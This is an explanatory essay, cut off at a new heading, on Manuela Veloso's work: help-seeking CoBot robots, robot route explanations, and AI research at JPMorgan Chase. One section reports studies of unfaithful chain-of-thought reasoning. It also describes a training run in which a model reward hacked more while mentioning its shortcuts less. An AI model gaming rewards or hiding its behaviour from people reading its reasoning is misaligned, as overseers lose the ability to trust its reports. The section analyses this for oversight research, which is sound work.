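# Manuela Veloso on human-AI collaboration and AI's role in society

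## Veloso's career and the robots that ask people for help

Manuela Veloso is a computer scientist who works on robots, automated planning and teams of cooperating machines. She grew up in Portugal, studied electrical engineering in Lisbon and moved to the United States in 1984. She had no early interest in robots or science fiction. According to JPMorgan Chase's *Head of AI research sees a collaborative future*, an interview write-up, she turned to robots because she wanted to see her programs' plans carried out in the world. She received her doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University in 1992 and taught there for a quarter of a century. She headed its Machine Learning Department from 2016 and is now professor emerita.

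She also helped to found RoboCup, an international robot soccer competition that first ran in 1997, with small, simple robots on a table-top pitch. When opposing teams began to block the robots waiting for a pass, her group changed its planning software so that the robot with the ball kicked it into open space for a teammate to collect. In a lecture reported in AIhub's *#AAAI2023 invited talk* (2023), she used the competition's slow improvement as an example of how large advances take years. She was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society in the field, until 2014.

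In July 2018 she took leave from the university to start an AI research group at JPMorgan Chase, the largest bank in the United States. On 19 February 2026 she announced on LinkedIn that she was stepping down, as Risk.net reported in *JP Morgan AI research founder and head departs*.

A robot is usually called autonomous if it does its task without a person steering or supervising it. Veloso calls her variant symbiotic autonomy, in which the robot acts on its own, recognises what it cannot do, and asks people or other systems for help with that part. The robot depends on others but is still autonomous because it decides when to ask, whom to ask, and what to do if nobody answers. *Developing The Perfect ‘Imperfect’ AI System* (Veloso, 2017), an essay for a general audience, extends the idea to all AI systems and argues that they should work out what lies beyond their ability and raise an alert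 when they reach it.

### Closed doors and lift buttons

Veloso's group developed the idea on the CoBots, short for "collaborative robots". A CoBot is a wheeled base that can move in any direction, with a touch screen, a depth camera, a laser range-finder and a basket, but no arms. The early robots could travel down a corridor, but they could not finish an errand if they reached a closed door or a lift whose button they could not press. In the JPMorgan Chase interview, Veloso recalled deciding that adding arms or improving the language software would not solve the problem, because a robot would always have some limitation.

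A newspaper column, partly reposted by OODA Loop, gives a livelier version. In it, Veloso woke at three in the morning in 2010, after a year of little progress, and realised that a robot that could not press a button could still ask a human to press it. *An Effective Personal Mobile Robot Agent Through Symbiotic Human-Robot Interaction* (Rosenthal, Biswas and Veloso, 2010), presented in May 2010, already described a CoBot that asked for help, so the year of little progress must have come earlier than the columnist says.

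They were also not the first to build a robot that asked questions. They cite a 1997 office robot that learned its surroundings from the people around it, and a 2003 system whose designers described it as asking questions. They claimed that the exchange of help between robot and people was new. Nobody supervises a CoBot, and it does something in return for the people who help it.

### Deciding when to ask

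Rosenthal and colleagues gave each action a probability *p* that the robot could complete it. For opening a door or lifting a cup, *p* is zero, so the robot always asks for help. For moving to a place, *p* changes from moment to moment because the robot may be unsure where it is.

The 2010 robot located itself by Wi-Fi signals. It kept many guesses about its position and took the average of the best cluster. It treated it as a warning if the standard deviation of that cluster rose above 200 centimetres, or if some guesses in the cluster meant it should drive on and others meant it should turn. If the robot asked for help, the visitor beside it touched the right spot on a map, and the robot spread new guesses around that spot, with some allowance for human error.

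They sent a CoBot through a schedule of twelve meetings on one floor, a route of about 818 metres, to find out how readily a robot should ask for help. It finished in 1,692 seconds without asking any questions. When either warning was enough to trigger a question, it asked 62 times and took 2,015 seconds, more than five minutes longer. When it asked only if both warnings came together, it asked eight times and took 1,653 seconds, a saving of 39 seconds, or about 2 per cent. Each question took eight seconds, with the person who knew the answer standing next to the robot.

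Five visitors who had never been in the building then followed a CoBot to four meetings each. Four said they would use it again. Four also thought it asked for help too often, including the one who would not use it again, who gave it the worst possible mark for this. Five people are too few to settle much, but the complaint is notable because these visitors were getting a guide in return for their help.

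### A ride in the lift

*Symbiotic-Autonomous Service Robots for User-Requested Tasks in a Multi-Floor Building* (Veloso, Biswas and colleagues, 2012) describes how the robot changes floors. Its planner checks the route in advance for stretches the robot cannot manage alone and marks a stop at each. At the lift, the robot asks whoever is there to press the up or down button, show on the touch screen which of the two lifts has arrived, and hold the door. It drives in by itself, asks the person to press the button for its floor and tell it when they get there, and then drives out.

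Passengers can let the robot out on the wrong floor, so it checks where it is as it leaves the lift, using a sensor to read markers the group put outside the lift doors on every floor. If it is on the wrong floor, it makes a new plan and asks for another ride. If nobody helps within five minutes, it emails the research group. MIT Technology Review's *Next generation robot needs your help* says the email goes to the whole office, but the engineers' own account, which is the better authority here, says it goes only to the research group.

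They tried all this in a two-week deployment on four floors of an office building, for two hours every weekday. More than a hundred occupants registered, and the robot completed 140 tasks, among them carrying printouts, snacks and money that one colleague owed another. The work took 9 hours and 13 minutes:

| How CoBot-2 spent its time | Duration |
|---|---|
| Driving | 6 h 17 min |
| Waiting for someone to move out of its way | 36 min |
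| Waiting for help with the lift | 1 h 2 min |
| Waiting for help from the people who had booked it | 1 h 18 min |

The robot spent a quarter of its working time waiting for help, an average of one minute per task. That was a small drawback, since it could not have left its floor without help.

### Deciding whom to ask

People already at the lift are the least inconvenienced by helping, because they were going to press the button anyway, but sometimes nobody is there. In *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks*, Rosenthal and Veloso (2012) observed two floors of their building and found that someone came to the lift about every five minutes on one and every ten on the other. Instead of waiting, a robot can drive to an office and fetch a person, but this interrupts them. In earlier work with Anind Dey, the two had found that office workers were willing to leave their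 desks to help a robot, for example by moving a chair out of its path.

They first recruited fifty people through a university website and surveyed them with a hundred questions about whom a robot should ask for help. For a lift ride, 60 per cent of the answers favoured looking for someone at the lift before trying an office. For making coffee, 80 per cent favoured trying the kitchen first. Most respondents said they would walk up to 15 metres to help, and 17.4 per cent would come from anywhere in the building. Their willingness also depended on how recently and how often the robot had asked before. If they had found the lift lobby empty, 69 per cent would help again within eight hours, but only 47 per cent would if somebody else had turned up there in the meantime, which made their trip unnecessary. These are questionnaire answers, and people may be less willing to help in practice.

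From the answers Rosenthal and Veloso built a formula for the expected cost of trying a given office. In slightly simplified notation it is:

cost = T + a[A + w(R + uU + (1 − e)(F + N)) + (1 − w)N] + (1 − a)N

Here T is the cost of driving to the office, and *a* is the chance that someone is in. A is the cost of asking, which depends on how busy the person is and how often the robot has asked before, and *w* is the chance that they agree. R is the cost of the helper's walk to the lift. U is the cost of a wasted walk, and *u* is the chance of one. The helper succeeds with probability *e*. F is the cost of a failure, and N is the cost of starting again with somebody else. The robot picks the office with the lowest total. After every refusal it must choose again among all the remaining offices, so the exact sum soon becomes too large to compute, and the working version replaces N with a fixed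 penalty.

A small example, purely illustrative and with invented numbers, shows how the formula behaves. A robot stands at a lift where the mean wait for a passenger is 60 seconds. An office is 10 seconds away, and a willing helper is there with probability *p*. The robot spends 10 seconds getting to the office. If the helper is there, they need another 10 seconds to come back together; if not, the robot returns alone and waits, which takes 70. The expected time is

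10 + 10p + 70(1 − p) = 80 − 60p seconds.

At *p* = 0.4 that is 56 seconds, slightly better than waiting, and going to the office is quicker whenever *p* is more than one third. With a mean wait of five minutes, as on the busier of the two real floors, *p* need only exceed one fifteenth. These figures include only the robot's time. If interrupting the helper counts as a further 30 seconds, *p* must exceed two thirds in the first case, and if it counts as 40 seconds or more, the trip to the office is never worthwhile in that case.

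The real robot follows the survey and always tries the lift first instead of going to an office, so it needs a rule for when to give up. Rosenthal and Veloso based theirs on a standard puzzle about a skier who must choose between renting skis each day and buying them, without knowing how long the season will last. A skier who rents until the total rent equals the purchase price, and then buys, never pays more than about twice what they would have paid had they known the season's length. Similarly, the robot waits for a limited time and then goes looking for help.

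In a simulation with 28 offices, a robot that always went straight to the offices nearly always found help in under three minutes. The combined method was slower, but faster than only waiting. It cut office visits by half on the floor with the five-minute wait and by a fifth on the other.

The trials on the real robot are harder to interpret. In the first phase, the robot only waited at the lift, and on 66 trips between floors it found help after one minute on average. (The two-week deployment also included 66 such trips, so this is probably the same data.) Lift traffic suggested a wait of five to ten minutes, and Rosenthal and Veloso attribute the much shorter wait to people following the robot out of curiosity. By the second phase, the novelty had worn off, and the robot waited an average of 190 seconds before it went to find someone. They count this as an improvement on waiting five to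 ten minutes. But 190 seconds is the time until the search began, not until help arrived, and the five-to-ten-minute estimate comes from watching lift passengers. A 2015 conference paper, included with workshop slides in Veloso's *Transparency in Robot Autonomy* (2017), puts the saving at four minutes per task.

### How far the robots travelled

*The 1,000-km challenge* (Biswas and Veloso, 2016) reports that the CoBots reached a combined 1,000 kilometres on 18 November 2014, a target set three years earlier. Veloso gave a figure of more than 1,200 kilometres in her January 2017 slides and again in her 2023 lecture. The newspaper column's "thousands of miles" is inconsistent with these technical accounts, since 1,200 kilometres is about 750 miles, so the figure to use is "more than 1,200 kilometres".

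In a news report from the CMU Robotics Institute, Veloso called the milestone a celebration of localisation and navigation, meaning the robots' ability to know where they are and find their way, and she credited the doctoral work of her student Joydeep Biswas. The distance alone does not prove that asking for help works. In the 2015 paper, the robots covered a mean of 4.79 kilometres before an operator had to step in when they used an older localisation method, and 8.13 kilometres with Biswas's method. On a floor with a large atrium, where people kept moving the furniture, the mean rose from 0.62 to 4.42 kilometres. Help from passers-by got the robots from one floor to another but did not keep them from getting lost. Even at 8.13 kilometres between interventions, an operator would have to step in about 120 times in 1,000 kilometres.

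### Who bears the cost

Veloso and colleagues took their deployment as support for the symbiotic model, in which people help a robot so that it will be free to help them later. Their data show that people helped but don't establish why. The crowd that followed the robot in the first days suggests the motive was curiosity, which is less likely to last. The researchers also timed how long the robot waited for help but did not measure the helpers' effort.

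Helping a robot clearly benefits people who booked a task, but the benefit is much less clear for someone who has never booked one and happens to be in the lift. Such people did help in 2012, and the favour was small, but they got nothing back that day. Twenty such robots in one building would need much more help from them. Veloso admitted to MIT Technology Review that the robots' need for help sometimes irritated people, and this was in a computer science building, where goodwill towards robots is presumably about as high as anywhere.

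Robots on a public street do not return the favour to people who help them. In *Encouraging Bystander Assistance for Urban Robots*, Yu, Hoggenmüller and Tomitsch consider a delivery robot that cannot press the button at a pedestrian crossing. The passer-by who presses it will not receive the parcel, so they propose making the request playful to give the bystander some amusement instead of a service. A Delft thesis, *Designing help-seeking strategies and affordances for non-humanoid robots in public spaces*, notes that robots on public roads do not yet seem to commonly ask people nearby for help, although doing so could make recovery from a breakdown much simpler.

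While the CoBots were still running, a commercial robot was already getting help from paid employees instead. When Tug, a hospital delivery robot from the Pittsburgh company Aethon, gets stuck, it contacts the company's support staff, and one of them steers it to its destination remotely. The business that profits from the robot therefore bears the expense. Veloso's method is cheaper and probably quicker for small favours at a lift, but Aethon's looks fairer for frequent or tedious ones. Roboticists have since made robots' requests more considerate by using planners that model each person's willingness to help as well as the situation. In a user study, one such planner got more help with fewer requests.

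### Limits that a robot does not notice

A robot can ask for help only if it can detect when help is needed. With a missing arm this is easy, because the engineers know about the arm and can write the request into the plan. So in the cases for which the CoBots became known, it was largely the programmers who recognised the limits. Veloso told MIT Technology Review that her robots worked from a preprogrammed list of situations, and that she hoped the next generation would determine on their own when they needed help.

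The robot's doubt about its location in the 2010 experiment comes closer to real self-assessment, but it also shows where self-assessment can fail. Both of the robot's warnings measure how much its guesses differ from one another, not how far they are from the truth. If all the guesses in the best cluster lie close together in the wrong corridor, their spread is small and they agree on the next move, so the robot drives on without asking for help. Office buildings are prone to this error because they have many similar corridors. When the robot left the lift, it was protected from this error only because the markers gave it evidence independent of its own estimates and of what the passenger told it.

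Veloso's wider proposal has the same gap. In her 2017 essay she imagines asking an AI system whether her keys are in her office. The system replies that it can see nothing that has a high probability of being a set of keys. That is a good answer if the system's probabilities are sound, but a system that is 95 per cent confident that a stapler is her keys will not ask for help. The problem is worse for a language-model agent, which carries out tasks by using software, than for a CoBot. Designers can list a CoBot's lack of arms as a known limitation, but the agent has no such obvious limitation, and it may be unable to distinguish a wrong step from a right one. Robots with arms still have this difficulty, since whether a robot can reach a lift button may depend on where people are standing.

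In the same essay, Veloso wrote that machines must also be able to explain their decisions so that people can correct or confirm them. By then, her group had CoBots that could describe their own routes in words.

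## Robots that explain what they did

In her 2017 essay, Veloso gave correction and trust as her two reasons for wanting explanations. She argued that people will hand decisions over to AI systems only when they have learned that the recommendations are trustworthy. Her example is an assistant that spends the night comparing cars and recommends a panda in the morning. The user has to be able to ask why it chose a panda and not a Porsche. The answer might reveal that the search went wrong, or that it worked and the assistant meant the Fiat Panda, a small car.

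Veloso's workshop slides from January 2017 list questions someone might ask a CoBot, including what happened by the lift, whether it managed to escort a visitor named Eric, and why it is late. In *Complex AI Systems Explain Their Actions*, Marquart (2016) quotes her imagining a conversation in which the robot describes the route it took and the person tells it to take a different one next time. At the time, her group was working on getting the robot to describe its route, and getting it to take the correction was the next step.

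This is too strong as a claim about trust. In the two-week deployment reported in 2012, office workers let a CoBot carry money to their colleagues, years before Veloso's group published a way for it to describe its route. They presumably did so because it usually arrived. The claim about correction is harder to dispute, because when a robot turns up late, people can't tell what to fix unless they know whether it lost its way or waited for a lift.

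### The Future of Life Institute grant

Veloso's funding for this work came partly from an AI safety programme run by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology. In January 2015 the institute published an open letter calling for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial". Many leading AI researchers signed it, and Elon Musk then committed $10 million. According to the institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, 37 of nearly 300 applicant teams were to share about $7 million from Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. The institute's later summary, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives a figure of $6.5 million for the first round.

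The projects ranged from the control of AI-driven weapons to the values of superintelligent machines. Thomas Dietterich led one on systems that face situations their designers never anticipated, a problem close to the gap in symbiotic autonomy.

Veloso's share was $200,000. According to the project summary for the Future of Life Institute's *Explanations for Complex AI Systems*, AI systems must be able to explain their actions, recommendations and inferences to be both safe and accepted. Veloso proposed to develop ways to mine a robot's time-stamped logs of sensor readings and actions, and to generate explanations from them that accounted for the robot's uncertainty about its surroundings. People would ask questions and then make any necessary corrections. She would test this on CoBots and quadrotors (small drones with four propellers).

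In *AI Researcher Manuela Veloso*, Kumar (2016) lists two papers as publications of the project. Both are about the routes CoBots take, a much smaller problem than the autopilots and medical assistants that the proposal also mentions. The second paper acknowledges the grant, but the first credits the US Department of Defense instead.

### From a route to sentences

In the first paper, Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso, in *Verbalization* (2016), define verbalization as the process by which a robot converts its own experience into language. They start from the observation that no single account suits everybody. An engineer looking for a fault wants every turn, while a person walking beside the robot may only want to know how far they have come. So they let the account vary along three dimensions:

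| Dimension | What it changes | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Abstraction | The vocabulary | Map coordinates; angles, distances and times; left and right turns; rooms, corridors and landmarks |
| Locality | The part of the route | All of it; one building or floor; the area around one place |
| Specificity | The amount of detail | Start, finish and totals; the same for each floor; every stretch of the route |

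Any route therefore has 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 possible accounts.

The program works from a map and a route. The map is a set of points joined by lines, each with a length and a travel time, and has labels for rooms, corridors, lifts and the bridges between buildings. The program first picks its vocabulary based on the person's preferences. It then labels the route with landmarks, cuts it down to the part the person asked about, and divides that part into segments. For each segment it fills in a template, a sentence with a gap for the name of a corridor or floor, and then it joins the sentences together. The researchers wrote the templates by hand, with a random choice between verbs such as "visited" and "passed" to avoid repetition.

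In one example, a robot travels from office 3201 on the third floor to office 7416 on the seventh. In the detailed version, the robot says that it started from office 3201, went through the 3200 corridor, took the lift to the seventh floor, took the bridge there, passed the kitchen, and went through the 7400 corridor to office 7416. Someone who asks only for the distance covered on the seventh floor hears, "I traveled 56.18 meters and took 75 seconds on the 7th floor."

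To test the program, they ran all 36 versions on 24 routes, producing 864 accounts, and counted the words and numbers in each. Detailed narratives averaged 55 to 104 words, depending on the vocabulary, and the shortest kind averaged 10 to 18. The test showed that the settings work, but it did not measure trust, because they did not ask anyone whether the accounts made the robot easier to understand or believe.

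The program also ran on planned routes, and at this stage the researchers did not distinguish these from routes the robot had taken. "I went through the 7400 corridor" could therefore describe a route the robot had only planned. That difference matters a good deal to a person deciding whether to believe the robot.

The robot also could not really answer the question about being late, because its templates have gaps for places, distances and times but not for causes. If it reports that it spent four minutes on one short corridor, the listener learns where the delay happened but has to guess why.

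There is better evidence that another method, coloured lights on the robot's body, helps people understand what it is doing. In a paper attached to Veloso's slides, Baraka, Rosenthal and Veloso showed online participants videos of a CoBot in nine situations, filmed from a distance. The lights indicated that the robot was making progress on a task, that something was blocking it, or that it needed help. The half of the participants who saw the robot with its lights off were significantly worse at working out what it was doing.

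### Asking for a different account

Office workers ask for things in ordinary speech, not in terms like "Level 4 abstraction", so the robot has to work out which kind of account they want. For *Dynamic Generation and Refinement of Robot Verbalization* (2016), Perera, Selvaraj and colleagues collected examples of such requests from 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person imagined that the robot had just arrived at their office, wrote a request for an account of its trip, read a sample answer, and then wrote a second request for a different kind of account. Each person did this twelve times, which produced 2,400 sentences in total.

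The learning task was to sort each sentence into one of six classes, high or low on each of the three dimensions. The best method, logistic regression, got 73.37 per cent right, compared with about 17 per cent for guessing. The researchers weren't troubled by the errors, since a person who gets the wrong account can ask again.

The survey probably made the task easier than it would be in a corridor. One question was how the respondent would ask the robot "to thoroughly recount its path", and anyone who copied the adverb into their answer revealed the intended class. When seven people then tried the system with new requests, it chose the intended class in 46 of 84 cases (55 per cent). Perera and colleagues report a success rate of 64 per cent because they also count eight cases in which the class was wrong but the person was satisfied. The participants themselves said that only 40 of the 84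 replies matched what they expected, while 12 almost did and 32 did not.

In their demonstration, the robot's full account says that it started at office 7717. When the user asks only about an open area on the way, the robot says it started from office 7407. The program probably cuts the route down to the part in question and treats the first remaining point as the start. Both replies use the same route data, but a person who heard only the second would be misled about where the robot had been.

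### Accounts that a system learns to give

An engineer can find that mistake and repair it, because the sentences come from a short program that reads a map. Zhu, Perera and colleagues, including Veloso, have since built a version for a humanoid robot, described in *Autonomous Narration of Humanoid Robot Kitchen Task Experience*. In *Verbalization of Service Robot Experience as Explanations in Language*, Selvaraj (2017) took on the harder problem of explaining a program that had learned to classify images. Because such a program doesn't store a list of reasons, he had to estimate which regions of an image had mattered most to the classification and then describe them in words.

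The difficulty is greater with language models, many of which write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, which researchers call a chain of thought, resembles the explanations Veloso asked for, but the model learned to write it in training, just as it learned to produce the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes reasoning as faithful when whatever in the question matters to the answer passes through the written steps. If it goes straight from question to answer instead, the reasoning is unfaithful, and the written steps may be plausible but have contributed nothing to the answer.

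Researchers often test this by adding a hint to a question, such as a line saying that a Stanford professor favours a certain wrong option. If the model switches to that option, they check whether it mentions the professor. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that one open-weight model, GPT-OSS-120B, acknowledged such hints in 93 per cent of its reasoning texts and in none of its final answers.

These rates are uncertain. In the same study, two ways of scoring the models' reasoning gave overall faithfulness rates of 70 and 83 per cent. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) also questions the test itself, arguing that a model can mention a hint that did not influence it, and that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This is a good reason to doubt any single percentage, but it does not much help the user of Veloso's car-buying assistant. A panda is an obvious mistake,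 but if a paid review had led the assistant to recommend the Porsche, the recommendation would look sensible, and only an honest account of the choice would reveal the review's influence.

Training can also make the accounts worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a good score without doing the task as intended. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning over the run, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

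Suppose the number of shortcuts grew in step with those signs. For every 100 at the start, there would be 126 at the end. The ones the model didn't mention would rise from about 11 to 46, and the ones it did mention would fall from 89 to 80. Someone who relied on the reasoning alone would conclude that the model was cheating slightly less.

This was one small run, and it did not produce a production model. But Google had a comparable run in which the penalty was calculated without access to the reasoning, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions in the first run. Even at the end of that run, the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts. That fits the view in Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) that written reasoning is a very useful tool and worth preserving. A CoBot could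 not have developed this problem, because nothing in its training rewarded one sentence over another.

### Checking the account against the record

The best reply on Veloso's side is that people can check the account instead of taking it on trust. Her grant proposal called for explanations drawn from logs of what a robot sensed and did. Extending that to language models is a natural inference from her work on robots. It matters more if AI agents may not do what they declare, as she has since come to suspect. An agent that writes software leaves a log of the files it opened and the commands it ran. If it reports that its program passed every test, people can check the log to see whether it ran the tests.

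The Google result supports this reply. The researchers could count silent shortcuts only because they could compare the model's reasoning with its solutions.

Language models can also help people read such records. *I Can Tell What I am Doing* describes RONAR, a system that uses a language model to turn a robot's recorded experience into a narrative, and reports that RONAR helped people recover from the robot's failures more efficiently. The narrative could leave something out, but people could still check it against the recording.

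Like the CoBot's templates, a log records what happened but seldom why. It would show that the car-buying assistant had read the paid review along with forty others, but not how much the review influenced it. To learn that, researchers have to look inside the model. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking, and that probes (detectors that read the model's internal activity) can pick it up as it happens. Probes could catch a shortcut that the model never mentions, but detecting a shortcut is still far from answering "why a panda?"

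Checking whether a robot's answer is true also takes skill and access to its logs. Veloso told Marquart that she wanted to empower "a random person who meets a robot" to ask it questions, but that person would not have the logs needed to check the answers.

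## AI research at JPMorgan Chase

Veloso was new to finance when she joined JPMorgan Chase in 2018. In *Why AI research really matters* (2026), an interview with Evident, a company that tracks AI at 50 banks, she recalls spending her first few months as a "sponge", listening to the business teams and learning what they did. She then set up seven research areas: learning from experience, data and knowledge, machine vision and language, multi-agent systems (several AI agents sharing an environment), optimisation and planning, secure and private AI, and safe interaction between people and AI. The group also had seven goals. TWIML's *AI Research at JPMorgan Chase with Manuela Veloso* (2020) gives the first three as eradicating financial crime, safely "liberating" data and perfecting clients' experience.

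Problems came from both the businesses and the researchers. The researchers put their solutions through peer review, then presented them to the business teams in a form that suited the teams' needs. Veloso started alone and built a group of more than 100 people. ThinkND's *Symbiotic Human-AI Interaction* (2024) gives a figure of 115 researchers with master's degrees or doctorates.

According to Evident, JPMorgan Chase published nearly 40 per cent of all the AI papers from the 50 banks during Veloso's time there. Charter, a publication about the future of work, gives 45 per cent for a single year. Her AI research team was also the largest at any of those banks, so some of that lead reflects its size, and a count of papers doesn't show how useful they were. Mousavizadeh and Ayles (2025), in *Meet 3 really innovative bank ai research chiefs*, name three pieces of research that fed into the bank's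 tools: FlowMind, which generates workflows, a system that processes emails, and one for dynamic pricing. They put no money value on any of them, which banks in general find hard to do. They quote the finance chief of CIBC, a Canadian bank, who found it difficult to link the hours AI saves directly to the bank's costs.

### The case for open-ended research

Veloso told Evident that research runs into many dead ends before a rare breakthrough, and that only such breakthroughs truly set a firm apart from its competitors. In *Manuela Veloso on how banks can make their AI dreams reality*, a Risk.net interview published after she left the bank, she compared AI to electricity, whose present uses nobody could have imagined at the start.

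The comparison is a good argument for open-ended research, but a weaker one for a bank doing it, because competitors can read published papers for free, and Veloso's group published more than any other bank's. Competitors can't easily assemble a group of a hundred people who know which outside results are worth using, though, and Veloso counted keeping up with new developments among her group's duties. She also accepted that not every bank needs its own group. A bank without one could take on graduate students as summer interns and give them its hardest problems.

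Evident reports that business lines at banks have since begun taking over ownership of AI from central teams, and that banks now expect the academics they hire to build more and publish less. Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan Promotes Halamish With Mandate to Accelerate AI Rollout* (2026) reported on 12 February that Guy Halamish would become chief operating officer of the bank's commercial and investment arm and appoint a chief data and analytics officer for each of its main businesses. Veloso announced her departure a week later. Risk.net's *People* column called it a related move, and the timing is consistent with that, but it doesn't prove that she left because of the reorganisation. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan AI Chief Teresa Heitsenrether Plans Year-End Retirement* (2026) reports that Heitsenrether, the bank's AI chief, is also leaving.

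A business line has good reason to fund a better way of pricing its own products, but less reason to fund work on a problem that every business shares, such as how people and AI agents should work together. If the central group were weaker, work on these shared problems would probably suffer most.

### Teaching a program to read price charts

One of the group's early projects began with a tour of the trading floor. Veloso noticed that the traders made decisions by looking at graphs rather than doing mathematics. She suggested training a neural network on pictures of the graphs to sort them into "buy" and "don't buy". According to AIhub's report of her 2023 lecture, the group reproduced people's decisions on historical data with 95 per cent accuracy.

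In the published experiment, *Trading via Image Classification* (2019), Cohen, Balch and Veloso labelled the charts using three textbook formulas that traders use as buy signals, rather than records of what traders had bought. The Bollinger bands rule draws a line two standard deviations below the 20-day average closing price, and signals a buy when the price has been under that line and closes above it again. RSI compares recent gains with recent losses, and MACD compares a 12-day average of the price with a 26-day one.

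They took daily prices from 2010 to 2017 for the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. For each formula, they drew 5,000 charts that ended on a buy signal and 5,000 that did not, all without names or labels. They shrank the charts to 30 by 30 pixels and had 16 classifiers, two of them neural networks, vote on each one. The vote agreed with the formula about 95 per cent of the time for Bollinger bands and RSI and about 80 per cent for MACD, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

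So the 95 per cent measures agreement with a formula, and it applies to traders only if they behave as the formulas do. Cohen and colleagues did not test whether traders do, but they had some reason to think so, because experts at the bank told them that experienced traders' intuitions came close to what their models recommended.

The figure also does not measure profit. Cohen and colleagues assumed that markets are efficient, meaning that prices already reflect public information and future movements are almost unpredictable. They did not calculate whether following the signals would have made money, and even a perfect copy of a formula can earn no more than the formula itself.

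Even as a copy, the program would do worse in daily use than 95 per cent suggests. Half of the test charts showed a buy signal, but on a real trading day few do. Apple's shares gave eight Bollinger signals in about 250 trading days in 2018. If the program got 5 per cent of each kind of chart wrong, it would catch nearly all eight signals, but it would also raise about 12 false alarms on the other 242 days, so most of its "buy" signals would be wrong. Cohen and colleagues point out that users could demand more certainty before the program gives a signal. It would then miss more of the real ones. In their trial on the 2018 chart, it found at least five of the eight.

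A bank that has the prices can compute the formula directly, without a picture. The method would be more useful where traders decide by eye and nobody can state the rule they follow. Testing that would require records of human decisions, which this study did not use.

### Predicting the next 20 steps

The group then tried to predict how a chart would continue. In *Visual Time Series Forecasting* (2020), Sood, Zeng and colleagues, including Veloso, trained a neural network to take a picture of a chart with 80 points and draw the chart shifted forward by 20 points. The first 60 points of the new picture repeat the last 60 of the old one, and the final 20 are the forecast. Each column of pixels represents one moment, and the brightness of its pixels gives a probability distribution over the possible values, so a blurred column means an uncertain forecast.

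They tested the network on two kinds of artificial data, on heartbeats and on share prices. On heartbeats, which repeat, it had much the lowest percentage error, with a score of 0.60 against 1.10 for the next best method, although it did badly on a second numerical measure. On share prices they compared it with, among other methods, a random walk, which simply predicts that the price will stay where it is, with more uncertainty the further ahead it looks:

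| Measure, for share prices | Better if | Random walk | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage error | Lower | 0.036 | 0.043 |
| Error relative to the usual change from day to day | Lower | 3.364 | 4.007 |
| Overlap between predicted and actual picture | Higher | 0.186 | 0.212 |
| Distance between predicted and actual pixel distributions | Lower | 0.475 | 0.511 |

The network does better only on the overlap score. Sood and colleagues conclude that numerical measures can mislead, because the network's curve, unlike a flat line, captures some of the ups and downs of real prices. They may be right about the shape of the curve, but a trader makes or loses money on the price. If share prices are as close to random as they say, a flat line is a sensible forecast. The network also did worse on the last measure in the table, which they had trained it to minimise.

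AIhub describes the predictions as very close to the real series on average, a description that is more accurate for the heartbeats than for the share prices. It also credits the group with being the first to treat such plots as images, but Cohen and colleagues cite earlier work that turned price charts into images and claim only to be the first to do it in their particular way.

### Slide decks on request

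In the same lecture, Veloso stressed that AI in finance is not all about trading. Another of her examples was making PowerPoint slides, a chore familiar to most bankers, and she connected it to the CoBots. A robot has a limited number of skills, but people ask for the same thing in many ways. "Go to Manuela's office," "Take me to Professor Veloso's office" and a request for the department head's office all call for the same trip, so the program has to match them to one skill.

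At the bank, the system's skill was building slide decks. An employee wrote a request, and the system collected data from several types of file and filled in the titles, text and figures of a template. The employee could then ask in writing for a change, such as making the figure titles black on every slide, and the system made it. Veloso had still been hoping in 2016 to add this kind of correction to the CoBots.

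Unlike the CoBots, which stopped at the lift and asked for help, the slide system delivered a finished deck and left the user to find the mistakes. A sales figure from the wrong file is harder to spot than a title in the wrong colour, because the slide looks just as finished with the wrong figure. AIhub suggests that the tool could save employees time, which is plausible, but anyone who checks every number against its source will lose some of that time again.

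### AI-first architecture

Veloso ended the lecture with a proposal for future work that she called AI-first architecture. For every task, you first ask whether AI could do it, "either fully or partially". If so, you develop the algorithms; if not, a person keeps doing the task. In 2023 AI mostly handled low-complexity problems, and she expected it to take on more and harder tasks as research progressed.

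In November 2025 Veloso spoke at a British school, and two students summarised the talk in NLCS's *How AI Thinks* (2025). They report her view that if AI helps with many of our tasks, people can spend more time on those that need human intelligence, and every field will progress faster. In an interview carried by RDP Internacional, a Portuguese radio service, she said that every company should have at least one person dedicated to AI.

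Veloso's rule covers whether AI can do a task but not whether using it is worthwhile. In July 2026, JPMorgan, her former employer, was advising its workers to think twice about their AI usage, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Wants Employees to Go Easy on AI Usage* (2026).

AI-first architecture is also in tension with symbiotic autonomy, which treats people as partners and assumes that robots will always have limitations. Under AI-first architecture, people do only the tasks that AI can't do yet, and only until the algorithms improve.

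The two ideas fit together if "always" means that AI will have some limitations at any given time, but not necessarily the same ones. AI-first architecture then determines which parts of a task people and AI each do, and symbiotic autonomy describes how those parts fit together. Help can also go from AI to people. Veloso told JPMorgan Chase that people would one day always be asking AI for assistance. At a 2023 symposium, in remarks quoted by Charter, she said that people cannot handle all the available information without AI, but that "we cannot give up on what we know". She still held this view after leaving the bank. In *IA e Humanos*, the abstract of a talk in Lisbon in May 2026, Veloso (2026) lists reasoning and the correctness of information among AI's challenges and looks forward to a "seamless integration" of people and AI.

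This is probably what she means, and it is a coherent position, but it is less reassuring than it seems. It implies that people will always have something to do, but not that they will have much to do or that it will be worth doing. For example, pressing a lift button for a CoBot requires little human intelligence.

### What is happening to jobs in banks

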